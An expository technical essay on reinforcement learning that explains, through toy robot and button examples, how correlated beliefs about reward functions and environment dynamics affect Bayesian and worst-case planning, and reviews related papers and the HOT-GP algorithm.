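# How an agent's uncertainty about rewards interacts with its uncertainty about environment dynamics

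## Rewards, dynamics and beliefs about both

An agent that acts over time can be uncertain about how the world responds to its actions (the dynamics) and about how good each outcome is (the reward function). Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from experience, has models for both kinds of uncertainty. Most of these models treat the two as independent, so that evidence about one does not change the agent's beliefs about the other. This assumption is wrong in many ordinary situations, and the error can change which action looks best.

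Suppose a small delivery robot is bringing a parcel to a house. It can cut across the front lawn or take the path, which takes longer. The robot's designers don't know whether the ground under the lawn is firm or soft (uncertainty about the dynamics) or whether the owner minds wheels on the grass (uncertainty about the reward). They have to build a robot that acts sensibly despite both uncertainties.

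### Value as reward times occupancy

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states (depot, lawn, path, door), actions, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action, and a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the agent has observed so far, and its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects by following it.

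In the robot example, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and handing over the parcel gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The robot reaches the door in three steps if it takes the path, so that policy has a value of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. Crossing the lawn takes two steps if the ground is firm. If the ground is soft, each attempt to drive off the lawn succeeds with probability 1/3, and otherwise the wheels spin and the robot stays where it is. Each step of driving on the lawn gives a reward of $-2$ if the owner minds and 0 if not.

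One can add up rewards in order of time, but it is often more useful to add them up by place. The occupancy $\mu(s,a)$ of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls these numbers state-action frequencies and derives the identity that the rest of the subject leans on. The expected reward at time $t$ is a sum over state-action pairs of the probability of being there times the reward. Weight each such sum by $\gamma^t$, add over all times, swap the order of the two sums, and the result is

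$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_{\pi,T}(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

Value is reward times occupancy, summed over states and actions. The occupancies themselves come from a bookkeeping rule: the discounted time spent in a state equals the probability of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the flow in from other states (and from itself). For a robot that cuts across firm ground, the lawn's occupancy is 0.9. On soft ground two thirds of the flow out of the lawn comes straight back, so the occupancy $x$ solves $x = 0.9 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} x$, which gives 2.25. The door's occupancy is 0.81 on firm ground and 0.675 on soft. Multiplying by the rewards gives the value of crossing in all four possible worlds:

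| Value of crossing | Owner indifferent | Owner minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground firm | 8.10 | 6.30 |
| Ground soft | 6.75 | 2.25 |

Crossing beats the path's 7.29 only if the ground is firm and the owner is indifferent.

The reward enters the sum linearly. If the cost of driving on grass were 1, halfway between 0 and 2, the value on firm ground would be 7.2, halfway between 8.1 and 6.3. The dynamics enter through the occupancy, which is not linear in the exit probability. An exit probability of 2/3 is halfway between those of soft and firm ground, but it gives a lawn occupancy of about 1.29, while the average of 0.9 and 2.25 is 1.575. The reason, according to Grand-Clément, is that the transition probabilities are the coefficients of the equations that determine the value. Computing the value therefore means inverting a matrix, and with several uncertain steps in a row the probabilities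 multiply one another.

### Two tables with the same margins

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty about rewards or dynamics as a probability distribution over the possibilities. The prior is its distribution before it sees any data, and the posterior is its distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the results sum to one. A joint prior over $(R,T)$ assigns a probability to every pair of a reward function $R$ and a transition function $T$. Summing it over $R$ gives the marginal prior over $T$, and summing it over $T$ gives the marginal prior over $R$.

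Suppose the robot starts at even odds on both questions. If its beliefs are independent, every cell of the joint prior is the product of its row total and its column total:

| Independent | Owner indifferent | Owner minds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground firm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ground soft | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The same totals are compatible with a quite different table:

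| Correlated | Owner indifferent | Owner minds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground firm | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ground soft | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two robots agree on how likely the ground is to be soft and how likely the owner is to mind, but they would draw different conclusions from evidence. Suppose the wheels spin once, which can only happen on soft ground. The first robot still gives even odds that the owner minds. The second raises its probability to 0.4/0.5, or 80%, although nobody has mentioned the grass. If instead the robot gets off the lawn at the first attempt, the probability of soft ground falls to 1/4, and the second robot's probability that the owner minds falls to 35%.

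The two robots also disagree about the expected value of crossing before any evidence arrives. Weighting the four possible values by their probabilities gives 5.85 under the independent table and about 5.45 under the correlated one. The difference comes from the covariance between reward and occupancy.

### Turning unknown parameters into part of the state

Beliefs change as the agent acts, so a good plan has to account for what the agent will have learned by the time it makes later choices. The Bayes-adaptive MDP handles this by defining a larger problem whose states, called hyper-states, are pairs of a physical state and a belief. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes this step as converting uncertainty about the dynamics into uncertainty about the current state of the larger problem.

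When the robot is on the lawn with even odds of soft ground, its next attempt to drive off succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$. Success leads to the hyper-state "at the door, soft with probability 1/4". Failure leads to "on the lawn, soft for certain", and from there each attempt succeeds with probability 1/3. Every probability in this enlarged problem is known, so an ordinary planning method can in principle solve it.

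When the reward is uncertain, the belief has to cover all four cells of the table. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this case with a prior distribution $p(R,T)$. The belief is the posterior given everything the agent has experienced, and the reward of a step is the average of $R$ under the current belief. After one failed attempt, the expected cost of another step on the lawn is 1.6 for the robot with correlated beliefs and still 1 for the robot with independent beliefs.

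A policy that is optimal in the enlarged problem is called Bayes-optimal. It explores exactly as much as is needed to maximize expected return. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a grid in which the agent knew the dynamics but had to find a hidden goal, so the reward was unknown. From the second episode onwards, Bayes-optimal search matched a policy that knew the goal's position. Posterior sampling, which draws one hypothesis, acts as if it were true and later draws again, needed six episodes to do the same.

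Exact planning is difficult because the number of hyper-states grows quickly. In the usual version for discrete states, the belief is a table of counts of how often each action has led to each state, and the predicted probability of a transition is its share of the count. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) point out in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that with $|S|$ physical states, planning $t$ steps ahead can mean considering $|S|^t$ hyper-states. Practical methods therefore use approximations. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, use a common one called the mean MDP, which freezes the belief during planning and updates it only between plans. In the lawn example, the planner then uses the average exit probability at every step, which gives an occupancy of 1.29 instead of the correct 1.575. The error arises because a frozen belief can't represent that a robot that fails once will probably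 fail again.

### Which doubt each literature kept

The framework allows uncertainty about both rewards and dynamics, but Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that most work on model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning treated only the dynamics as unknown. The rationale was that dynamics are often hard to model in advance, whereas the designer sets the reward from knowledge of the domain. There were exceptions from 1999 onwards. Even when both were uncertain, researchers commonly wrote the belief as a product, with one factor for each unknown transition probability and one for each unknown reward. This product treats rewards and dynamics as independent, as the independent table does on a smaller scale.

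Work on learning from fixed datasets also often models uncertainty about the dynamics but not the rewards. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, keep a distribution over candidate dynamics models and evaluate them all with one shared reward function. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) likewise treats the transition dynamics as the random quantity. Ma and Lee place a prior on both, but they measure uncertainty about transitions and rewards separately and then combine the two scores. Their guarantees allow a prior to be correlated across state-action pairs, so that experience with one pair informs beliefs about another, but this is different from a correlation between the rewards $R$ and the transitions $T$.

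Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone whom the observer assumes to be pursuing it. In the classic set-up, the observer knows the dynamics but not the reward. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, for example, define IRL as learning from observed behaviour together with the system's dynamics. Bayesian versions put a prior on reward functions, partly because infinitely many of them may fit the same behaviour.

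IRL is a form of value learning, which covers any design in which the agent treats the correct reward function as unknown and infers it from evidence. Another form is the assistance game (also called cooperative IRL), in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. In other designs, the agent learns from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, or from instructions and corrections.

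Value learning also changes what the agent observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent receives a numerical reward at every step, but a value learner may never receive one. Grand-Clément gives a small example of how much this matters. There is one state and two actions, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that can't see its rewards can guarantee an expected return of at most 5, by tossing a coin at each step. An agent that can see them tosses the coin once, learns which action is better and takes it from then on, for an expected return of 9.5.

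### Why the two doubts are linked

The simplest reason is that both can depend on one hidden fact. A lawn that was seeded last week is likely to be soft, and its owner is likely to be protective of it. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to recent seeding. Suppose too that softness and a protective owner each have a probability of about 89% on a recently seeded lawn and 11% on an old one, and that they are independent given the lawn's age. The four joint probabilities then match the correlated table above almost exactly.

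*Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2018) builds this structure into the Bayes-adaptive MDP by making both the transition function and the reward function depend on a single latent parameter. Its examples of latent parameters are road conditions, human goals and the identities of objects. The last is perhaps the clearest, since whether a cup is glass or plastic affects both what happens when a robot arm drops it and how much the drop matters. Zintgraf and colleagues similarly use a short learned vector to represent the whole task. Naming the hidden fact doesn't remove the dependence, since an agent unsure about the seeding is still unsure about softness and protectiveness together.

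Uncertainty about rewards can also be linked to uncertainty about dynamics because people define rewards by consequences. Suppose everyone knows that the owner cares only about ruts, and that each failed attempt to drive off the lawn leaves a rut, which carries a reward of $-3$. The owner's wishes are then fully known, but the expected reward for driving on the lawn is $-3 \times \tfrac23 = -2$ on soft ground and 0 on firm ground. As a function of state and action, the reward is therefore as uncertain as the ground and perfectly correlated with it.

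If the reward $r(s,a,s')$ depends on the next state $s'$, then $R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s,a,s')$, so the reward function $R$ depends on the dynamics. Grand-Clément studies this case using the worst case over a set of allowed pairs of rewards and dynamics instead of a prior, and notes that most papers with both kinds of uncertainty assume that rewards don't depend on the next state. Without that assumption, computing the worst case for even one fixed policy can be as hard as finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, a standard example of an intractable problem.

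Finally, evidence about the reward often depends on the dynamics, because people choose things partly for what they expect to follow. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of someone choosing between two cars, who may be considering how well each will age. An observer who assumes that such choices directly reveal rewards will mistake means for ends. Van Roy illustrates this with a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People preferred clips that showed progress up the ladder, and a policy trained on the reward inferred from their choices stalled at the top rung.

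This last kind of link can appear even when the prior has none. Suppose the robot starts with the independent table and watches the owner, who knows the ground and chooses the route with the best value, drive it round by the path. This rules out the one world in which crossing is better and leaves a probability of 1/3 on each of the other three. The probability that the owner minds rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and it now depends on the ground. If the robot later learns that the lawn is soft, the probability falls back to 1/2, because soft ground also explains the detour. If it learns that the lawn is firm, the probability rises to 1.

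## Planning when beliefs about reward and dynamics are correlated

In the lawn problem, the correlation lowered the expected value of crossing by about 0.4, but this did not change the decision because the path was already the better choice. One can easily construct a problem in which the correlation determines which choice is better.

An agent stands in a corridor with a button and two closed rooms, A and B. Pressing the button opens one of the rooms, and the agent goes in. The agent thinks the button is equally likely to open A or B. One room is worth +10 and the other −10, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the one worth +10. Instead of pressing the button, it can take a safe option that pays 3. All payoffs are immediate, so discounting doesn't matter.

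The value of pressing depends on how the wiring relates to the rooms' contents, which this description leaves open. If someone wired the button to lead visitors to the good room, pressing yields +10 for certain. If someone built the corridor as a trap, pressing yields −10 for certain. If the wiring is independent of the rooms' contents, the expected value is 0.

| Beliefs | Opens A, A good | Opens A, B good | Opens B, A good | Opens B, B good | Value of pressing |
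| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly correlated | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | +10 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Perfectly anti-correlated | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −10 |

The marginal beliefs are the same in every row. For intermediate cases, let $\rho$ be the correlation between "the button opens A" and "A is the good room". Pressing is worth $10\rho$, so it beats the safe option when $\rho$ is above 0.3, that is, when the button leads to the good room with probability above 65%.

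An agent that assumes independence always takes the safe reward of 3. It gets 7 less than it could have if the beliefs should have been perfectly correlated, and loses nothing by this choice if they should have been anti-correlated. If the safe reward were −3 instead, the same agent would press the button, and in the anti-correlated case it would lose 10 when it could have lost only 3.

### The covariance of reward and occupancy

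For any one pair $(R,T)$, the value of a policy is reward times occupancy, summed over states and actions. An agent that is unsure about both factors has to average this sum over its joint prior. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so what remains is the average of each product $\mu_{\pi,T}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$. The mean of a product of two random quantities is the product of their means plus their covariance, which gives

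$$\mathbb{E}[V(\pi)] = \sum_{s,a} \Big( \mathbb{E}[\mu_{\pi,T}(s,a)]\;\mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mu_{\pi,T}(s,a),\,R(s,a)\big) \Big).$$

In the two-room problem, each room's mean reward is 0, so the value of pressing comes entirely from the covariance between each room's occupancy and its reward. With perfectly correlated beliefs, the agent enters room A half the time and always finds +10 there, so the mean of occupancy times reward is 5. Room B contributes another 5, for a total of 10. With anti-correlated beliefs, each room contributes −5, for a total of −10. With independent beliefs, both covariances are zero, so the total is 0.

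The covariance at a given state and action is zero if the agent knows the reward there, or if the policy visits them equally often under every dynamics hypothesis. For example, suppose the agent also receives an unknown reward for standing in the corridor, and this reward is perfectly correlated with the button's wiring. The correlation doesn't affect the value of pressing, because the agent stands in the corridor once whatever the wiring is. So beliefs about $R$ and $T$ can be strongly dependent without the dependence affecting the value of a particular policy.

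The marginals also limit how much the correlation can matter, because the absolute value of a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. For each room, the standard deviation is 1/2 for the occupancy and 10 for the reward, so the covariance lies between −5 and 5, and the extreme cases in the table reach both limits. For driving on the lawn, the standard deviations are 0.675 and 1, and the covariance in the correlated table is −0.405, which is the whole gap between the two robots' estimates. Even the most favourable correlation could add only 0.675 to the independent estimate of 5.85, so crossing would still fall short of the path's 7.29. A designer who knows only the marginals can therefore sometimes tell in advance that the correlation cannot change the choice.

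### When a planner may use the mean reward

One way to handle the covariance is to average the reward separately within each dynamics hypothesis. Suppose the agent will receive no information about the reward while it acts. Once $T$ is fixed, the occupancy of its policy is then just a number, and it comes out of the average over $R$:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(\pi)] = \sum_{T} P(T) \sum_{s,a} \mu_{\pi,T}(s,a)\; \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)\mid T].$$

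The planner needs only one reward function for each dynamics hypothesis, the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[R \mid T]$. With 20 candidate reward functions and 5 candidate dynamics, this reduces up to 100 reward–dynamics pairs to 5, one for each dynamics hypothesis, with no loss. In the perfectly correlated two-room problem, the conditional mean for "opens A" assigns +10 to room A and −10 to room B, and the conditional mean for "opens B" does the reverse, so the planner correctly computes a value of +10.

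Averaging the reward across dynamics hypotheses loses this information. Each room then has a mean reward of 0, and the planner values pressing at 0 in all three rows of the table. The planner also has to keep the conditional mean rewards for each dynamics hypothesis while the agent acts, because the agent's reward estimate changes as its beliefs about $T$ change, even if it never observes a reward.

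The best-known result in this area says that a single mean reward is enough. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that has watched an expert and holds a posterior over the expert's reward function. They proved that the agent maximizes its expected value by planning as if the posterior mean were the true reward. The proof uses the linearity of value in the reward. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the vector of values over starting states is

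$$V^\pi(R) = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. The value from one starting state is a row of weights multiplied by $R$, and the weights are occupancies. The expected value is the same row multiplied by $\mathbb{E}[R]$, so the policy that is best for the mean reward is best on average.

(The printed theorem makes a stronger claim. It measures loss by the $p$-norm of the shortfalls from all starting states and states that the same policy minimizes the expected loss for every $p$. The argument works for $p=1$, where the norm is a plain sum, but not in general. Take two starting states and two equally likely reward functions. Suppose that the policy that is best for the mean reward loses 1 from a different starting state under each reward function, so that its Euclidean loss is always 1. Another policy might lose 1 and 1.1 under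 one reward function and nothing under the other. It is worse on average, but its expected Euclidean loss is only about 0.74. None of this affects an agent that maximizes expected value from a given start.)

One of the two conditions for the mean-reward result is that the dynamics are known or independent of the reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume a single known transition function, which rules out correlation. If the dynamics are uncertain but independent of the reward, $\mathbb{E}[R\mid T]$ is the same for every $T$, so the agent can use one reward function throughout, though it still has to plan under uncertain dynamics.

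The other condition is that the agent learns nothing more about the reward. If it does learn more, its behaviour will depend on what it learns, so occupancy will covary with reward even when the dynamics are known. In Grand-Clément's example with one state and two actions, the agent that sees its rewards takes the good action far more often than the bad one. The resulting covariance accounts for its entire advantage of 4.5 over an agent that can't see them.

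*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this condition explicit. It modelled learning from a human as a game in which the human and the robot take turns acting during a learning phase, and the robot then acts alone during a deployment phase. In deployment the robot gets no more observations that bear on its reward, so it should maximize the mean reward under its current belief. Doing this in the learning phase would generally be a mistake, since the robot can still learn from the human.

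### Why averaging the transition function is unsafe

The mean MDP also replaces the dynamics with their mean, $\bar T = \mathbb{E}[T]$, which can give the wrong mean occupancies when an outcome depends on several uncertain transitions. In the two-room problem, $\bar T$ describes a button that opens A or B at random. For a single press, this gives the correct mean occupancy of 1/2 for each room.

Suppose a prize worth 10 lies behind two doors in a row, each with its own button, and the agent knows all the rewards. The installer wired either both buttons correctly or both wrongly, in which case neither door opens. If the two cases are equally likely, the agent has a 1/2 chance of reaching the prize, so trying is worth 5. The mean transition function treats the buttons as independent, each with a 1/2 chance of working. A planner that uses it calculates a 1/4 chance of reaching the prize and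 a value of 2.5, so it wrongly prefers a guaranteed reward of 3. Averaging the dynamics separately within each reward hypothesis doesn't fix this error, because there is only one reward hypothesis.

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) shows that the mean transition function does give a policy's mean value if the unknown transition probabilities at different states are independent and the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. The probability of moving to a state is then uncorrelated with the value of being there, so the covariance is zero. The two buttons violate the independence condition because one wiring mistake affects both. The lawn violates the no-revisit condition because the robot may try several times to drive off the same soft patch.

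Adding a clock to the state prevents revisits, which is why Luis and colleagues regard the no-revisit condition as harmless, but it violates the independence condition. "Lawn at step 1" and "lawn at step 2" become different states, but both have the same ground, so their transition probabilities are not independent. The planner still underestimates the lawn's occupancy.

Luis and colleagues also point out that the mean of several deterministic transition functions is stochastic. The two-room agent knows that the button always opens the same room, but under $\bar T$ each press opens a room independently at random. A planner that uses $\bar T$ might therefore recommend pressing again after a bad outcome, even though a second press would give the same result.

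A safer approach is to keep a weighted list of complete models. If each model has its own rewards and transitions, the list can represent any correlation between them. This kind of problem is usually called a *multi-model MDP*. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) takes the weights as given and looks for a policy with the highest mean return. The value of a state now depends on which model is true, so an ordinary value function no longer measures it. A policy that uses the history can in principle do better than one that uses only the current state and time, because the history contains evidence about the true model. In the paper's experiments, however, its own algorithm, which ignores history, outperformed existing algorithms for history-dependent policies.

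The difficulty comes from the transitions. According to Grand-Clément, maximizing a weighted average of returns is easy when the models differ only in their rewards, since one can average the rewards, but NP-hard when their transitions differ. (An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems.)

Little direct evidence shows how much correlation matters in such models. *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020) used 200 scenarios to estimate the loss from ignoring uncertainty in transitions and rewards when planning, and found that the loss was significant. But the estimate covers both uncertainties together, so it doesn't separate the effect of their correlation from the effect of the uncertainties themselves.

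### Independence as a working assumption

Much current theory assumes that beliefs about reward and dynamics are independent. The main results of Luis and colleagues concern the variance of a policy's value under the agent's posterior, which an agent can use to explore where the variance is high. Earlier methods gave only an upper bound on this variance. Luis and colleagues derived an equation whose solution is the exact variance, assuming a known reward and their two conditions on the dynamics.

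The paper's appendix extends the result to unknown rewards under Assumption 4, that transitions and rewards are independent random variables. The paper states this assumption for one state-action pair at a time but interprets it to mean that one can sample a whole MDP by drawing its transition function and reward function separately. The extended equation has only one new term, the variance of the immediate reward. Without independence, the variance of the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows also includes their covariance.

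This omission would be serious in the two-room problem. If the agent's beliefs are independent, pressing the button yields +10 or −10 with equal probability, so the variance of its value is 100. If they are perfectly correlated or perfectly anti-correlated, the variance is 0 because the agent already knows what reward it will get. An agent that wrongly assumed independence and explored where variance is high would favor pressing the button, even though it would learn nothing about the button's value by doing so.

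The independence assumption also appears in the design of learned models. In 2026, Lin and colleagues trained 100 neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the reward together as a Gaussian distribution with a diagonal covariance matrix. Within a network's prediction, a surprisingly high reward therefore carries no information about the next state. Drawing a whole network at random could still link rewards to transitions, since networks that disagree about transitions may also disagree about rewards. Their analysis excludes this link because it uses a shared reward function.

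### HOT-GP: exploration with a joint model

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) introduces HOT-GP, a learning algorithm built around the missing covariance between beliefs about reward and dynamics. It works in the ordinary reinforcement learning setting, where the agent sees a reward at every step but initially knows neither the reward function nor the dynamics. Like other model-based methods, HOT-GP alternates between acting in the real environment, fitting a model to the results, and training a policy on steps simulated with the model.

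The model is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A mean function gives the best guess at every input, and a covariance function specifies how deviations from that guess go together. HOT-GP uses a neural network as the mean function. The input is a state and an action, and the output is the next state together with the reward. The covariance of the output has the block form

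$$\begin{pmatrix} K_{ss} & K_{sr} \\ K_{sr}^{\top} & K_{rr} \end{pmatrix},$$

where $s$ stands for the next state and $r$ for the reward. Conventional Gaussian process models treat the outputs as independent given the input, which sets $K_{sr}$ to zero. Bayrooti and colleagues learn it from data. Estimating an unrestricted covariance would be too expensive, so they use a simplified form in which the covariances between outputs are linear combinations of the covariances between inputs.

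The algorithm explores by being optimistic. For each simulated step, it takes the predicted distribution of the reward, cuts off everything below a threshold percentile and draws a reward $\hat r$ from the rest. It then sets the next state to its expected value given that reward. For a Gaussian prediction with means $m_s$ and $m_r$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[s' \mid \hat r\,] = m_s + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s',r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\,(\hat r - m_r).$$

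Suppose the model predicts that a running robot will move 1 metre (standard deviation 0.2) and receive a reward of 1 (standard deviation 0.5), with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. If the algorithm draws an optimistic reward of 1.5, it places the robot at 1.16 metres. With a correlation of zero, it would combine the high reward with the predicted position of 1 metre, and the policy would train on a bonus unrelated to where the robot ends up.

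A correlation is likely in such tasks because their rewards often depend on the consequences of the agent's actions. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner receives a reward for the forward speed of its torso, minus a small penalty for effort. If a model's predictions of how far a movement will carry the runner are uncertain, its predictions of the reward are uncertain too.

Bayrooti and colleagues tested HOT-GP on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. These were Half-Cheetah, two robot-arm tasks called Reacher and Pusher, a version of Reacher with rewards only near the target, and two mazes with rewards only at the goal. They also tested it on one task in VMAS, a simulator for robot teams, in which a robot has to visit as many valuable cells as possible before time runs out. The threshold percentile started at 10% and rose over training to 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the variant.

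The baselines included soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns without a model, and MBPO, a model-based method that uses an ensemble of neural networks with diagonal covariance. The most relevant MuJoCo baseline was an optimistic version of MBPO. It draws high rewards in the same way as HOT-GP but uses the ordinary expected next state, because its model does not link reward to next state. Bayrooti and colleagues also ran their own Gaussian process model with greedy planning, which uses only the mean predictions, and with a form of Thompson sampling that draws the next state at random.

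HOT-GP did best where exploration was hard:

- On Half-Cheetah, the variant with the lowest final threshold matched SAC's final performance after 250,000 steps in the environment, where SAC needed 3 million.
- On the sparse version of Reacher, HOT-GP learned much faster than both versions of MBPO at all four levels of action penalty.
- On the simpler maze it did no better than greedy planning with the same model. On the harder maze, greedy planning failed to learn anything useful, and the most optimistic HOT-GP variant did best.
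- On the VMAS task, it reached the best performance of a strong model-free method, DDPG, within 200,000 steps, though only slightly ahead of DDPG itself. H-UCRL, an optimistic method that ignores the link between reward and state, hadn't reached that level by then, even when it had access to the true reward function.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the joint model, because optimistic MBPO both lacks the covariance and uses an ensemble instead of HOT-GP's Gaussian process. Bayrooti and colleagues argue that MBPO's uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated, and when they removed a limit that keeps those estimates from growing, MBPO failed to learn Half-Cheetah at all. Some of HOT-GP's advantage may therefore come from better uncertainty estimates overall rather than from the covariance.

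An ablation on the VMAS task is more informative. When Bayrooti and colleagues removed the correlation between next state and reward but left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, performance fell. They averaged the VMAS results over 10 runs and present the ablation as learning curves, without a single number for the size of the drop. This is direct evidence that the covariance helps, but it comes from one task. The method also takes longer to run because fitting the Gaussian process takes a lot of computation.

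HOT-GP covers only part of the problem because it links each step's reward only to the next state of that step. In the two-room problem, it would capture the correlation between the button's wiring and the reward if the agent received the reward on pressing the button, but not if the agent collected it several steps later in another part of the building.

### Planning for the worst case

A planner that has no joint prior, or does not trust the one it has, can list the pairs $(r,P)$ of rewards and transition probabilities that it considers possible and choose the policy with the best worst-case return. This problem is a robust MDP, and one can picture it as a game against an adversary who picks the worst pair. Grand-Clément's notes from November 2026 cover the case in which both rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain and the possible rewards may depend on the transition probabilities.

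In the two-room problem, if the planner considers only the two worlds in which the button opens the good room, pressing it guarantees +10. If the planner considers all four combinations of wiring and room arrangement, the worst case for pressing is −10, so it chooses the safe option worth 3. Ignoring a link between rewards and transitions can only add possible worlds, which can lower the guarantee but never raise it. A worst-case planner that ignores the link therefore errs toward caution and misses opportunities. A Bayesian planner that wrongly assumes independence can be either too cautious or not cautious enough.

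When only the rewards are uncertain, the worst-case problem is fairly easy, again because return is linear in the reward. Grand-Clément shows that the planner can use a policy that depends only on the current state, however the rewards in different states are linked. If there are finitely many possible reward functions, a linear program finds the best such policy.

Uncertain transitions require more structure. The standard condition, called s-rectangularity, is that the set of possible worlds splits state by state, so that the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. Rewards and transitions within a state may still be linked. The two-room problem as described violates this condition because it links the wiring in the corridor to the rewards in the rooms. Forcing the set to split by state would bring back the worlds in which the button opens the bad room, and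 the guarantee would fall to −10. Attaching the payoff to the move from the corridor into a room avoids this, because the link then lies entirely within the corridor.

When the reward $r(s,a,s')$ depends on the next state $s'$, Grand-Clément proves that replacing it with its average over next states, $\hat r(s,a)$, leaves the return of every policy unchanged. The effective uncertainty set is the set of pairs $(\hat r, P)$, where $P$ gives the transition probabilities. If this set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, the standard results still hold: some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, a version of the usual dynamic programming equation characterizes it, and the planner's guarantee is the same whether the planner or the adversary commits first.

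Convexity is where the link between rewards and transitions causes trouble. A set is convex if it contains every blend of its members, but $\hat r$ multiplies $P$ by $r$, so a convex set of pairs $(r,P)$ can have an effective set that is not convex. Take the two worlds in which the button opens the good room and blend them with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The payoff for entering A becomes $10(1-2\lambda)$, that for entering B becomes $-10(1-2\lambda)$, and the button opens A with probability $1-\lambda$. The expected reward for pressing is

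$$\hat r = 10(1-2\lambda)^2.$$

Halfway between the two worlds, the payoffs cancel and the button is a coin flip, so the expected reward from pressing it is 0. A planner that counts such blends as possible worlds can guarantee only 0 from pressing and takes the safe 3, although pressing yields +10 in both original worlds. Grand-Clément gives a similar example in which the expected reward is $\lambda^2$, so the effective set does not contain the midpoint between two possible worlds.

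The trouble disappears if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, because the effective set is then the original set. Rewards and transitions within a state can then be linked in any way that keeps the set convex. The trouble also disappears if the reward for each outcome is fixed and only the transitions are uncertain, as when the owner is known to care only about ruts. The expected reward for driving on the lawn is then a linear function of the transition probabilities, so the effective set stays convex and the problem remains tractable.

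Computing the worst case is NP-hard when uncertain rewards depend on the next state. The proof, which Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding, encodes a network as a one-step problem. The adversary chooses the probability $x_j$ of moving to each point $j$ of the network, and the reward for arriving at $j$ is minus the total probability of the points connected to $j$. Since $x$ determines both the transitions and the rewards, the expected reward is $-x^\top A x$, where $A$ records which points are connected. By a classical theorem, the lowest expected reward the adversary can achieve is $-1 + 1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest group of mutually connected points. Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore find $\omega$, which is NP-hard.

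A common way to remove the reward's dependence on the next state is to insert an extra state for each transition and attach the reward there. This works when rewards are fixed, but uncertain rewards that are linked can end up spread over several states, so the uncertainty set no longer splits state by state. Grand-Clément's theory still holds without convexity if the planner drops the link between rewards and transitions, letting the adversary choose the two independently and separately for each state and action. An optimal policy then needs neither memory nor randomization. In the two-room problem, this planner takes the safe 3.

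## Learning about the reward from observations that show no reward

An agent whose beliefs about reward and dynamics are correlated can learn about the reward without observing it, as the delivery robot did when its wheels spun on the lawn.

An observation is reward-free if it contains no reward signal and no human statement about the reward. Let $D$ be a set of reward-free observations whose probability depends only on the dynamics and the agent's own actions, so that $P(D \mid R,T) = P(D \mid T)$. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability $P(R,T) = P(R \mid T)\,P(T)$ by $P(D \mid T)$. This changes the weight of each dynamics hypothesis but leaves $P(R \mid T)$ as it was. Summing over the dynamics gives

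$$P(R \mid D) = \sum_T P(R \mid T)\, P(T \mid D).$$

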